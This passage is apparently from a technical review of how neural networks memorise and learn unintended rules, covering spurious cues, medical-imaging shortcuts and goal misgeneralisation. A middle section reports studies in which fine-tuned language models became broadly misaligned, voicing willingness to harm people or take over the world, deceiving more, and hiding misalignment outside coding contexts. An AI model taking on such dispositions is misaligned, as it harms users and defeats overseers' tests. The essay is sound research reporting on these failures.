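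The bound also leaves some errors unexplained. Language models have often invented references to books and articles, even though such references usually appear many times in training text, so few should be one-offs. Kalai and colleagues suggest that networks may represent these references poorly. The additional errors are consistent with a lower bound, but they mean that the share of one-off facts can't predict a model's error rate on every subject.

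### Limiting what a network can memorise

If memorisation helps with rare cases, limiting it should reduce accuracy on those cases most. In the example with 1,000 training examples, if the model forgets one uncommon kind, average error rises by only 0.05 percentage points, but error on that kind rises from zero to 50%.

The clearest evidence that Feldman cites comes from training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. In one comparison, it reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Other researchers found that the images that networks trained this way got wrong, but ordinary networks got right, were outliers or atypical. Accuracy also fell more for poorly represented groups.

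Feldman argues that the theory also explains why compressing a network affects some groups more than others. Feldman and Zhang expect methods that shrink models or shorten training to harm under-represented groups most. This follows if compression removes memorised labels, but neither paper tested compression. Differential privacy restricts memorisation by design, whereas compression might remove other things first.

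### When memorising replaces learning

The long-tail theory assumes the learner has no better way to predict a rare example's label. If a core feature would predict the label, memorising the example can stop the network from learning that feature. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows this by training a model on two versions of the same task.

In both versions, the core feature matches the label in every example, while a spurious cue matches it in 90% of them. The cue also has a larger scale, so the model learns it faster. The versions differ only in whether each example contains its own random noise, like the irrelevant pixels in a photograph.

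Without the noise, the model starts by using the cue and soon gets the ordinary examples right. It still gets the exceptions wrong, and it can fix those errors only by using the core feature. It therefore shifts weight to the core feature and eventually classifies new exceptions correctly too.

With the noise, the model instead memorises the exceptions, as in Puli and colleagues' experiment. It can then fit the training data without learning the core feature, and it follows the cue on new exceptions.

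Bayat and colleagues prove that, with enough noise features and a strong enough cue, a linear classifier follows the cue on practically every new example as the training set grows. If the cue is unrelated to the label in testing, the classifier's accuracy is 50%, even though it fits every training label.

They conclude that a spurious correlation doesn't always cause poor generalisation by itself, and that the harm comes from combining it with memorisation. This holds for their task, where the core feature is always good enough, but it doesn't cover cases like the smudged cows, where the core feature is too weak.

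You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for this kind of memorisation in a standard image network trained on Waterbirds. They use "neuron" to mean a channel, a group of units that apply the same filter across an image. For each of the four groups of photographs, they found the neurons with the largest gradients, meaning those where a small change would most affect the network's loss on that group. They then set as many as three of these neurons to zero.

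This changed training accuracy by up to 12.0 percentage points in the minority groups, but by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups. Replacing the neurons' weights with small random values gave similar results. Accuracy on minority test photographs stayed relatively stable, which suggests that the neurons had stored information about particular training photographs.

The network's accuracy before the change shows how much memorisation could explain:

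| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Land birds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Water birds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Water birds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

The gap between training and test accuracy is about 12 points in each minority group and under 1.5 points in each majority group, as one would expect if the network had memorised some of the exceptions. But the network got more than half of the land birds on water wrong even in training. So most of its failures on that group came from exceptions it had never fitted, whereas the model in Bayat and colleagues' example fits them all. The largest change that You and colleagues measured is also only 22 photographs, because the training set has 184 land birds on water.

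Setting neurons to zero is a very small-scale form of pruning, a common compression method. Here it removed what the network had stored about rare training examples without much harm to its performance on rare test cases. Compression should therefore harm performance on rare cases only if it removes something that was helping the network with new inputs.

### When each effect should dominate

Memorising an example should help when the network can't infer the label from the rest of the data and what it stores also applies to similar inputs. A photograph of a rare breed that looks unlike other cows meets both conditions. A photograph of an ordinary cow on sand fails the first, because the cow's shape is enough to classify it. It also fails the second if the network identifies the photograph by a pattern of pixels that no other photograph shares.

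Memorising rare examples should help most when many kinds of example appear about once, most labels are correct, and the model has to answer every question. If the model can decline to answer, failing to memorise a fact may not lead to an error. Memorising should hurt most when a strong cue predicts the correct label for most examples, there are few exceptions, and each input contains plenty of detail for the network to recognise it individually.

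Both effects can occur in the same network, and average error can hide the harm. The benefit in Feldman's theorem is an average over all inputs, so a network could gain several points of accuracy from memorising rare breeds while still misclassifying most cows on sand.

Researchers can test whether memorisation helps by removing what the network memorised and testing it on new cases of the same kind. When Feldman and Zhang removed memorised photographs, accuracy on similar test photographs fell by 27 points, so memorising them had been useful. When You et al. disabled the neurons that mattered most to minority training photographs, minority test accuracy hardly changed. To show that memorisation had stopped a network from learning the core feature, researchers also have to prevent memorisation during training and check whether accuracy on new exceptions rises.

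## Do language models and agents learn unintended rules?

A wrong rule can affect nearly everything a language model does, whereas in an image classifier it produces wrong labels. Developers usually take a model that already has many abilities and fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example conversations, which often fit more than one rule.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tune models on simple conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The user is always right, so "check the arithmetic" and "agree with the user" both fit every example. The rules differ only when the user is wrong, for instance by proposing 8 for 48 and 18, and the fine-tuned models often confirmed such answers too. They then tried seven kinds of further training that reward a model for being consistent with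 itself, without any new labels. Each kind increased the confirmation of wrong answers more often than it reduced it.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, gave small models trained from scratch a similar choice between rules. Each problem showed three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and the model had to supply the third token that matched the pattern. In one version, every token appeared only in the A role or only in the B role, so a model could memorize each token's role instead of comparing tokens. Models were nearly perfect on ordinary tests, but when Li and Webb swapped the roles, those trained with 100 different tokens failed, while those trained with a larger vocabulary still succeeded. A plausible reason is that a long list of roles is harder to learn than the comparison, as in Yang and colleagues'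 account of shortcuts.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on programming tasks answered with insecure code. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that it was willing to hurt people or wanted to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Because every training example was a coding task, the data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when someone asks for code", and a broad one, "act against people's interests".

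*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that they chose afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, the rate on the eight questions was 7.5%. A control model fine-tuned on secure code gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect.

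The table gives their results for GPT-4o on other tests, where a higher score is better.

| Test | Insecure code | Secure code | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 26.9% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Truthful answers | 63.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Completing 240 neutral sentences | 77.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The model still refused almost every harmful request, so fine-tuning had not simply erased its safety training. The largest drop was in the deception test, which is arguably the most similar to giving someone insecure code without a warning.

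The effect is less reliable in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, nearly all with two random seeds. Only the two largest instruction-tuned models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code controls with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. Across 13 models including GPT-4o, model size correlated with the strength of the effect (0.67), but Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two largest effects could explain this correlation.

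Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice made all 12 models tested more misaligned, and the correlation with model size rose to 0.90. This result is weaker evidence that the models learned a broad rule, because the test includes questions about harm and safety, which bad medical advice directly involves.

### Is the broad rule easier to learn?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad change is the easier solution for a model. This would make sense if pretraining had already given the model general features for harmful or deceptive behaviour. The model could then fit the insecure code by strengthening one of these features, while the narrow rule would also need a condition that limits the behaviour to code.

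In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule on one dataset to look for the narrow rule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that a model can come close to the narrow rule during training even if it ends up misaligned. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning on insecure code and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code control. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, these copies had on average already learned 93% of the task. But they had not finished training, and they may have been more misaligned than their controls by an amount too small to detect. The results are compatible with a broad rule that fits the last part of the data more easily. When models were fine-tuned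 on medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, after about 39% of the task.

### Data that look harmless

The training examples don't have to be harmful. In another 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on outdated bird names changed a model's apparent identity even on topics other than birds. The data fit the rule "use old names for birds", but they also fit "write like someone from the time when people used those names".

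Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat found similar effects with political views in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, in dry academic prose that passed moderation, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set. Fine-tuning on the right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, and fine-tuning on the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

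On eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", the right-leaning economics model gave unsolicited extreme content in 28% of its answers. A model fine-tuned on conservative-sounding answers about music did so in 51%, and the original model did so in none.

A dataset for ordinary business use contained fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant. On average, it moved GPT-4.1 to the left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did.

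Graham and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting, in which they showed the original model five of the training examples before each question. Prompting reproduced most of the shift on new economics questions. On other subjects, it usually shifted answers in the same direction but by less, and with the right-leaning examples it reproduced little of the shift. Fine-tuning therefore did more than reveal what the model already associated with the examples.

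Part of the change may be superficial. Models trained on right-leaning answers also preferred to turn right at a fork in the road, which suggests they had learned associations with the word "right" as well as a political outlook. The effect was also smaller in an established opinion survey, where the model's partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The open model Gemma-3 shifted by an average of 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left, compared with 0.19 and 0.17 for GPT-4.1.

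### Predicting how far a change will spread

Several studies from 2026 found that measurements could predict where a learned behaviour would appear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, made this prediction using only the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. They measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to that average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

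Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer with the strongest correlation, which makes single prompts look more predictable than they probably are. The general pattern still held across many layers.

The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. The test questions looked more like requests for advice than like coding tasks.

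Li and colleagues use these results to dispute the popular explanation that fine-tuning gives the model a general "evil persona". When they told the original models to act evil, they found almost no correlation between distance and harmfulness on average. But the correlations varied widely between the four models they tested, from −0.66 to +0.69.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the spread to the model's default persona, the helpful assistant it imitates without special instructions. They fine-tuned 120 models to adopt habits such as mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts, the instructions placed before a conversation. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those learned under some more unusual prompts stayed confined to those prompts. The further a prompt's activations were from the default before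 training, the more its habits tended to stay confined to it (the correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another).

To test whether closeness to the default causes the spread, they trained a model to give its default responses under a "playful" prompt, then trained it to flatter users under the same prompt. The gap between the flattery rate under that prompt and the average rate under other prompts fell from 26 percentage points to 6. The same preparation reduced the gap for goblins only from 62 points to 51. Closeness to the default therefore affects how far a habit spreads but doesn't fully determine it.

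Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, instead predicted behaviour outside the training subject from the rate of the same behaviour within it. They converted each rate p to a score z, the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, for example, and a rate of 84% becomes about 1. For each pair of subjects, the scores fell close to a straight line,

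z_outside = α + βz_within,

and five models of different designs shared roughly the same line. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, for instance, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 31% of questions on the other subject. At 90% on medical questions, the rate on the other subject would be 61%.

When Mukherjee and colleagues used the line to predict the results of a model left out of the fit, it typically explained 67% of the variance for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. There were exceptions, such as one model with a slope of 0.16 for unsafe advice that spread from extreme sports to medicine, where the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

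Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual regularisation mostly moved models along the line, so unsafe advice spread less only when the model had also learned it less well. But training only the last three layers produced a flatter line than training only the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. In the one model with a full comparison reported, the line was also flatter than when training changed every layer. A network can therefore learn a rule that spreads less, even though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce it.

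### Are narrow datasets a fair test?

Full training uses far more varied data than these experiments. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on narrow datasets is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and they recommend mixing in ordinary data.

Graham and colleagues tried this by adding one ordinary example for each economics example. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, which remained significant in all ten subjects, while the right-leaning model's shift remained significant in only two. So the objection is partly right about the size of the effect.

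Mixed data can also make the problem harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code combined with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The models seemed aligned on standard questions, even when much of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt about coding preceded the same questions, misaligned answers became more common as the share of insecure code rose. The examples of good behaviour had ruled out misbehaving everywhere but still fit a rule of misbehaving whenever the context resembles coding, which a test without such contexts would miss.

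Unintended spread has also occurred in a commercial product. According to Zhao, Wu and colleagues, OpenAI found that rewarding metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona had led its chatbot to mention goblins in other conversations. This change is much milder than general misalignment, but it arose without a dataset designed to produce it.

Some reported effects depend on details of the data unrelated to misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of this effect. Once the lengths were equalised, models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) says researchers still disagree about why misalignment spreads so broadly, partly because differences in set-up prevent them from testing the explanations against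 one another.

### Surnames and confident false answers

A spurious cue can remove a language model's uncertainty when it has to guess a fact, such as a person's birthday. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birth city and employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute. Otherwise, the attribute was a random choice from all the possible values.

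They trained small language models on descriptions of half of these people, then asked about people who were not in the training data. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. If ρ = 0, a well-calibrated model gives each city a probability of about 1%, so a method that detects uncertainty can easily flag the answer as a guess. If ρ = 0.9, the city associated with the surname has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/100, or 90.1%. The model can then be confident about someone who was not in its training data, and it will be just as confident for the roughly one in ten people for whom its answer is wrong.

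Wang and colleagues tested several detectors. Some measured the uncertainty of the model's output, and another used a linear probe to detect signs of a false answer in the model's internal activations. Some worked well when surnames carried no information, but most became unreliable at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented facts to an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model.

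Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people didn't solve the problem. As ρ increased, models refused less often when they should have refused, and they recalled fewer facts about people from the training data. Models with a billion parameters did no better in this respect than models with 100 million, though even the largest were tiny by current standards.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, using real factual questions. They estimated how strong an association was by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Models reported more confidence and gave the same answer more consistently when the association was stronger. For two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with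 the strongest associations. These results agree with the surname experiment but are less conclusive, because the researchers didn't control the associations, and facts that often appear together may differ in other ways.

### Answering from sentence structure

The cue can also be grammatical. Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in training text. If most questions with a certain structure concern geography, a model can learn to treat the structure as a cue for a geographical answer. This works until someone uses the same structure to ask about something else.

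Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on artificial data in which sentence structure correlated with subject. The correlation reduced the models' performance on questions about entities, and the models sometimes followed structure over meaning. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of the problem in GPT-4o, Llama-4-Maverick and an OLMo-2 model on part of an existing collection of instructions, so it isn't limited to data designed to cause it. They recommend varying sentence structure within each subject, which would supply cases that distinguish following structure from following meaning.

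### CoinRun and the wrong goal

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn a rule that amounts to pursuing the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a 2022 study, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

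This is called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from an ordinary failure on unfamiliar inputs because the agent keeps its skills and uses them for something the designers didn't intend. The agent acts as if reaching the end were its goal, but the term describes only this behaviour, not what happens inside the network.

Langosco and colleagues prevented the failure by moving the coin in 2% of training levels. They didn't test smaller percentages, where an agent might lose too little reward by ignoring the coin for training to correct this behavior.

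### When average reward permits the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this possibility as a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their example is a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is. A level is one maze, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A policy's return is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1.

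Most training levels don't separate the goals, because every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a share α of them, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return on the true goal. In deployment, such levels make up a larger share, β. The theorem states that if

α ≤ ε,

then some policy comes within ε of the best possible average return in training, but perfectly pursues the proxy goal in deployment and loses more than βC in true return.

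The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. This policy loses nothing on levels that don't separate the goals and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 1%, a mouse that ignores the cheese can be within 0.01 of the best training return. If every level in deployment separates the goals and C = 0.8, the mouse loses more than 0.8 there. For the same reason, a classifier with a low average error can fail on an entire rare group.

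The theorem shows only that a model can learn the wrong goal even when training is near-optimal. We cannot use it, or the counting arguments about learned goals, to predict what training will produce without evidence about inductive bias.

### Minimising the worst regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different training objective, based on regret. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's return. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the policy is trained to minimize its regret on them.

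Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner. The table uses made-up returns for three mazes.

| Maze | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Cheese behind a solid wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary picks the maze with the cheese elsewhere, even if that maze was rare in the original training data, so the mouse gets a large penalty if it keeps ignoring the cheese. An adversary that sought the lowest return could just as well pick the maze with the wall, where no policy can do better and the mouse learns nothing.

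The guarantee holds when the agent can observe the whole level, because some policy is then best on every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. If the agent can't observe the whole level, the bound must also include the regret that no single policy could avoid.

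This works only if the possible levels include those where the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to different behavior, and if the reward is correct on those levels. The designers don't need to know in advance which levels those are, or what the proxy goal is. But if the reward is wrong on these rare levels, training on more of them would teach the wrong goal.

### How well regret-based training worked

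Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simple grid worlds. In one, cheese was usually in the corner, and in another, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training levels, so collecting as many as possible was a good proxy goal, but in deployment there were more keys than chests.

With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents learned the wrong goal when few levels distinguished it from the intended one. Such levels had to make up about 10% of the training data to prevent this in the corner and key worlds, but 1% was enough in the dish world. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

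Regret-based methods usually did better, because they selected the rare levels more often. In the corner world, all of them learned the right goal when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. The strongest combination created new levels by making small random changes to high-regret ones, and it calculated the best possible return for each level exactly. It did well in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

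Such an algorithm is available for a small maze but not for most real tasks. A more practical method estimates the best possible return from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. In the key world, agents rarely achieved a high return by chance on the levels that mattered, so this estimate was too low and the estimated regret was small. With this estimate, the method that modified levels did worse than ordinary training.

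The adversary also has to find the rare levels before it can select them. In the main experiments, its changes never turned an ordinary level into one that separated the goals, so every method failed when the training source contained no such levels. In a further test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. Training could then produce the right goal even when the original source contained none.

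## Can tests show which rule a model has learned?

Researchers exposed the wrong goal in CoinRun by moving the coin, which they knew to do because they understood the game. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually doesn't know which details of an X-ray might lead the model to a wrong diagnosis. The standard check is average accuracy on held-out cases, which can be high even if the model fails on the patients who most need a diagnosis.

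### Averages that hide a failing group

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain is easy to see on later X-rays. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a standard network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its score for ranking X-rays with a collapsed lung above other X-rays was 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

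About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated rather than the dangerous untreated cases. The network's positive predictions were right 90% of the time for cases with drains and 60% of the time for those without.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. One label covers several kinds of case, and the average hides poor performance on some of them. This can happen without a spurious cue. A network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, which were rare and hard to see.

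They compared three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list the groups in advance and label them in the test set, but they will miss any group they didn't think of. A reviewer can instead look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. This depends on the reviewer recognising the pattern, and a very rare group may produce too few errors for anyone to notice.

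The third way is to let an algorithm sort the test images into clusters by the network's internal features, then compare error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, the known subgroups were almost equally common in both clusters, so clustering would not have revealed them. One reason may be that training encourages networks to discard details that don't affect the label, such as how a machine took the image (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026). Clustering may therefore work best for cues that the network uses, like the drains.

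Checking only the groups that hospitals record, such as sex, can also suggest the wrong cause. Earlier studies had found that models detected collapsed lungs less well in one sex than the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a significant gap in the original data, where drains were more common in one sex, but no significant gap after the researchers made drains equally common in both. They concluded that drains caused a large part of the gap.

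The exact scores on CXR14 should be treated with some caution because its labels came from radiology reports and nobody checked them image by image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore repeated its main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. It found that newer models, which process both images and text, can also fail on particular diagnoses despite good average accuracy.

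### COVID-19 models that recognised the source

Researchers trained many early models for detecting COVID-19 on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They used 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from CXR14, a dataset from a single US hospital. Any feature that identified the source therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

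The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on positive and negative images from one region of Spain, expecting fewer misleading differences between the two groups. Those models also did much worse on images from other sources.

DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, to find out what the models used. The maps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, whose style differed between sources. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same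 size. Only four had as large an effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one.

Testing a model at a new hospital can fail to reveal that it relies on a cue if that cue also works there. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. These cues may therefore explain some of the networks' remaining performance in the outside test. Simpler models did no better, though DeGrave and colleagues did not use the reweighting that made model size matter in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

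Developers can also test a dataset for cues before they train on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for particular cues. With these detectors, the researchers found that sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a widely available collection. They found no such cues in three other datasets, but they tested only for cues they had built detectors for.

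### Does test accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

Across large numbers of models, accuracy on the training distribution is often closely related to accuracy elsewhere, although the COVID-19 models suggest that it is a poor guide. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on ordinary test data and on data from a different source. They converted the accuracies to the bell-curve scores described earlier for unsafe advice and flattery, then fitted a straight line relating the two sets of scores. The table gives R², the share of the variation in scores on the different-source data that the line explains.

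| Training data | Outside test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new test set built in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A new test set built in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
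| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Outside accuracy was usually lower than ordinary accuracy, but could be predicted from it. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line relating the two accuracies. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar lines in fine-tuned language models, with an R² of at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of subjects in their main comparison.

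Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model of two classes, each a round cloud of points in d dimensions. In the new source, the distance between the clouds' centres is multiplied by α and their spread σ by γ, and the centres also move by β in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|z_outside − (α/γ) z_ordinary| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ)/d),

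where z is the bell-curve score. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so the move hardly affects its answers. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an ordinary accuracy of 84% becomes about 76% outside, and 97.7% becomes about 92%.

The linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data can break down if the shift isn't random with respect to what the models have learned. Reversing a spurious cue isn't random in this sense, because it changes the data in the direction that some models rely on. The relationship also weakens when the shift changes the shape of the data distribution. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise varied in the same way as the photographs.

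The clearest exception was Camelyon17, in which models detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove this variation.

### Why the line can hold across architectures but not seeds

R² can be very high even when models trained with different random seeds differ as much as D'Amour and colleagues found in their stress tests. R² measures the scatter around the line relative to the total variation among models, and models of different designs vary a great deal.

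Suppose the outside scores of many different models have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 0.05. Then R² is 1 − 0.05²/0.5², or 0.99. Copies of one model trained from different seeds all have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so the line predicts nearly the same outside accuracy for each of them, but their actual outside accuracies still scatter around it. At an accuracy of around 75%, a standard deviation of 0.05 is about 1.6 percentage points, so the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 7 points apart.

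Some of the scatter comes from the test set. Miller and colleagues suspected that many near-identical images, such as those from one tissue slide, make a test set effectively smaller than it looks. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, such images increased the variation in outside accuracy.

### Benchmarks that can't reveal a spurious cue

Some researchers see the line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that it instead shows a fault in the benchmarks. A test can reveal that a model relies on a cue only if the cue becomes misleading enough in the new data.

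Suppose shape and background both have an average score of 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. One classifier uses only shape, and another weights shape and background equally. The table shows how accurate each would be as the background changes.

| Background in the new data | Shape only | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 84% | 92% |
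| Half as strong | 84% | 86% |
| No information | 84% | 76% |
| Reversed | 84% | 50% |

If the background only becomes half as informative, the classifier that uses it still does better on both tests, so reliance on the background looks harmless on the benchmark. That classifier does worse than the other only when the background's strength falls below about 41% of its training value. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states more generally that the correlation between cue and label has to reverse or become sufficiently weak for this to happen.

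Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that a benchmark that meets their conditions should not produce a strong positive relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on data from outside sources, but most leading benchmarks do. An exception is a version of the handwritten digits dataset in which colour correlates positively with the label in two sources and negatively in a third. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), standard methods did well on the first two sources and badly on the third.

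Their argument is a good reason not to use such benchmarks to judge whether a method removes spurious cues. It doesn't show how often cues reverse in real use. If reversals are rare, a developer can still rely on the line.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of reversals inside the standard benchmarks. They searched the outside test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set, although the test set as a whole showed the usual positive relation. Such a search can always find some groups by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when the groups are this large and their members share recognisable content.

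### Changing only the suspected cue

A paired-input test, such as swapping the markers on X-rays, compares a model's answers to two inputs that differ only in the suspected cue. A change in the answer shows that the model responds to the cue, even if its accuracy on every available dataset is high.

Comparing two groups of natural photographs is a weaker test, because the groups usually differ in more than the feature being tested. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) examined four collections that researchers use to compare how models treat pictures of men and women. A classifier could predict the person's gender better than chance from colour alone, from the background, or from the objects in the picture. A model that treats the two groups differently might be responding to any of these rather than to gender.

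Paired tests normally require someone to suspect the cue first. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this step for text classifiers. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
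3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and a second language model checks the edits.
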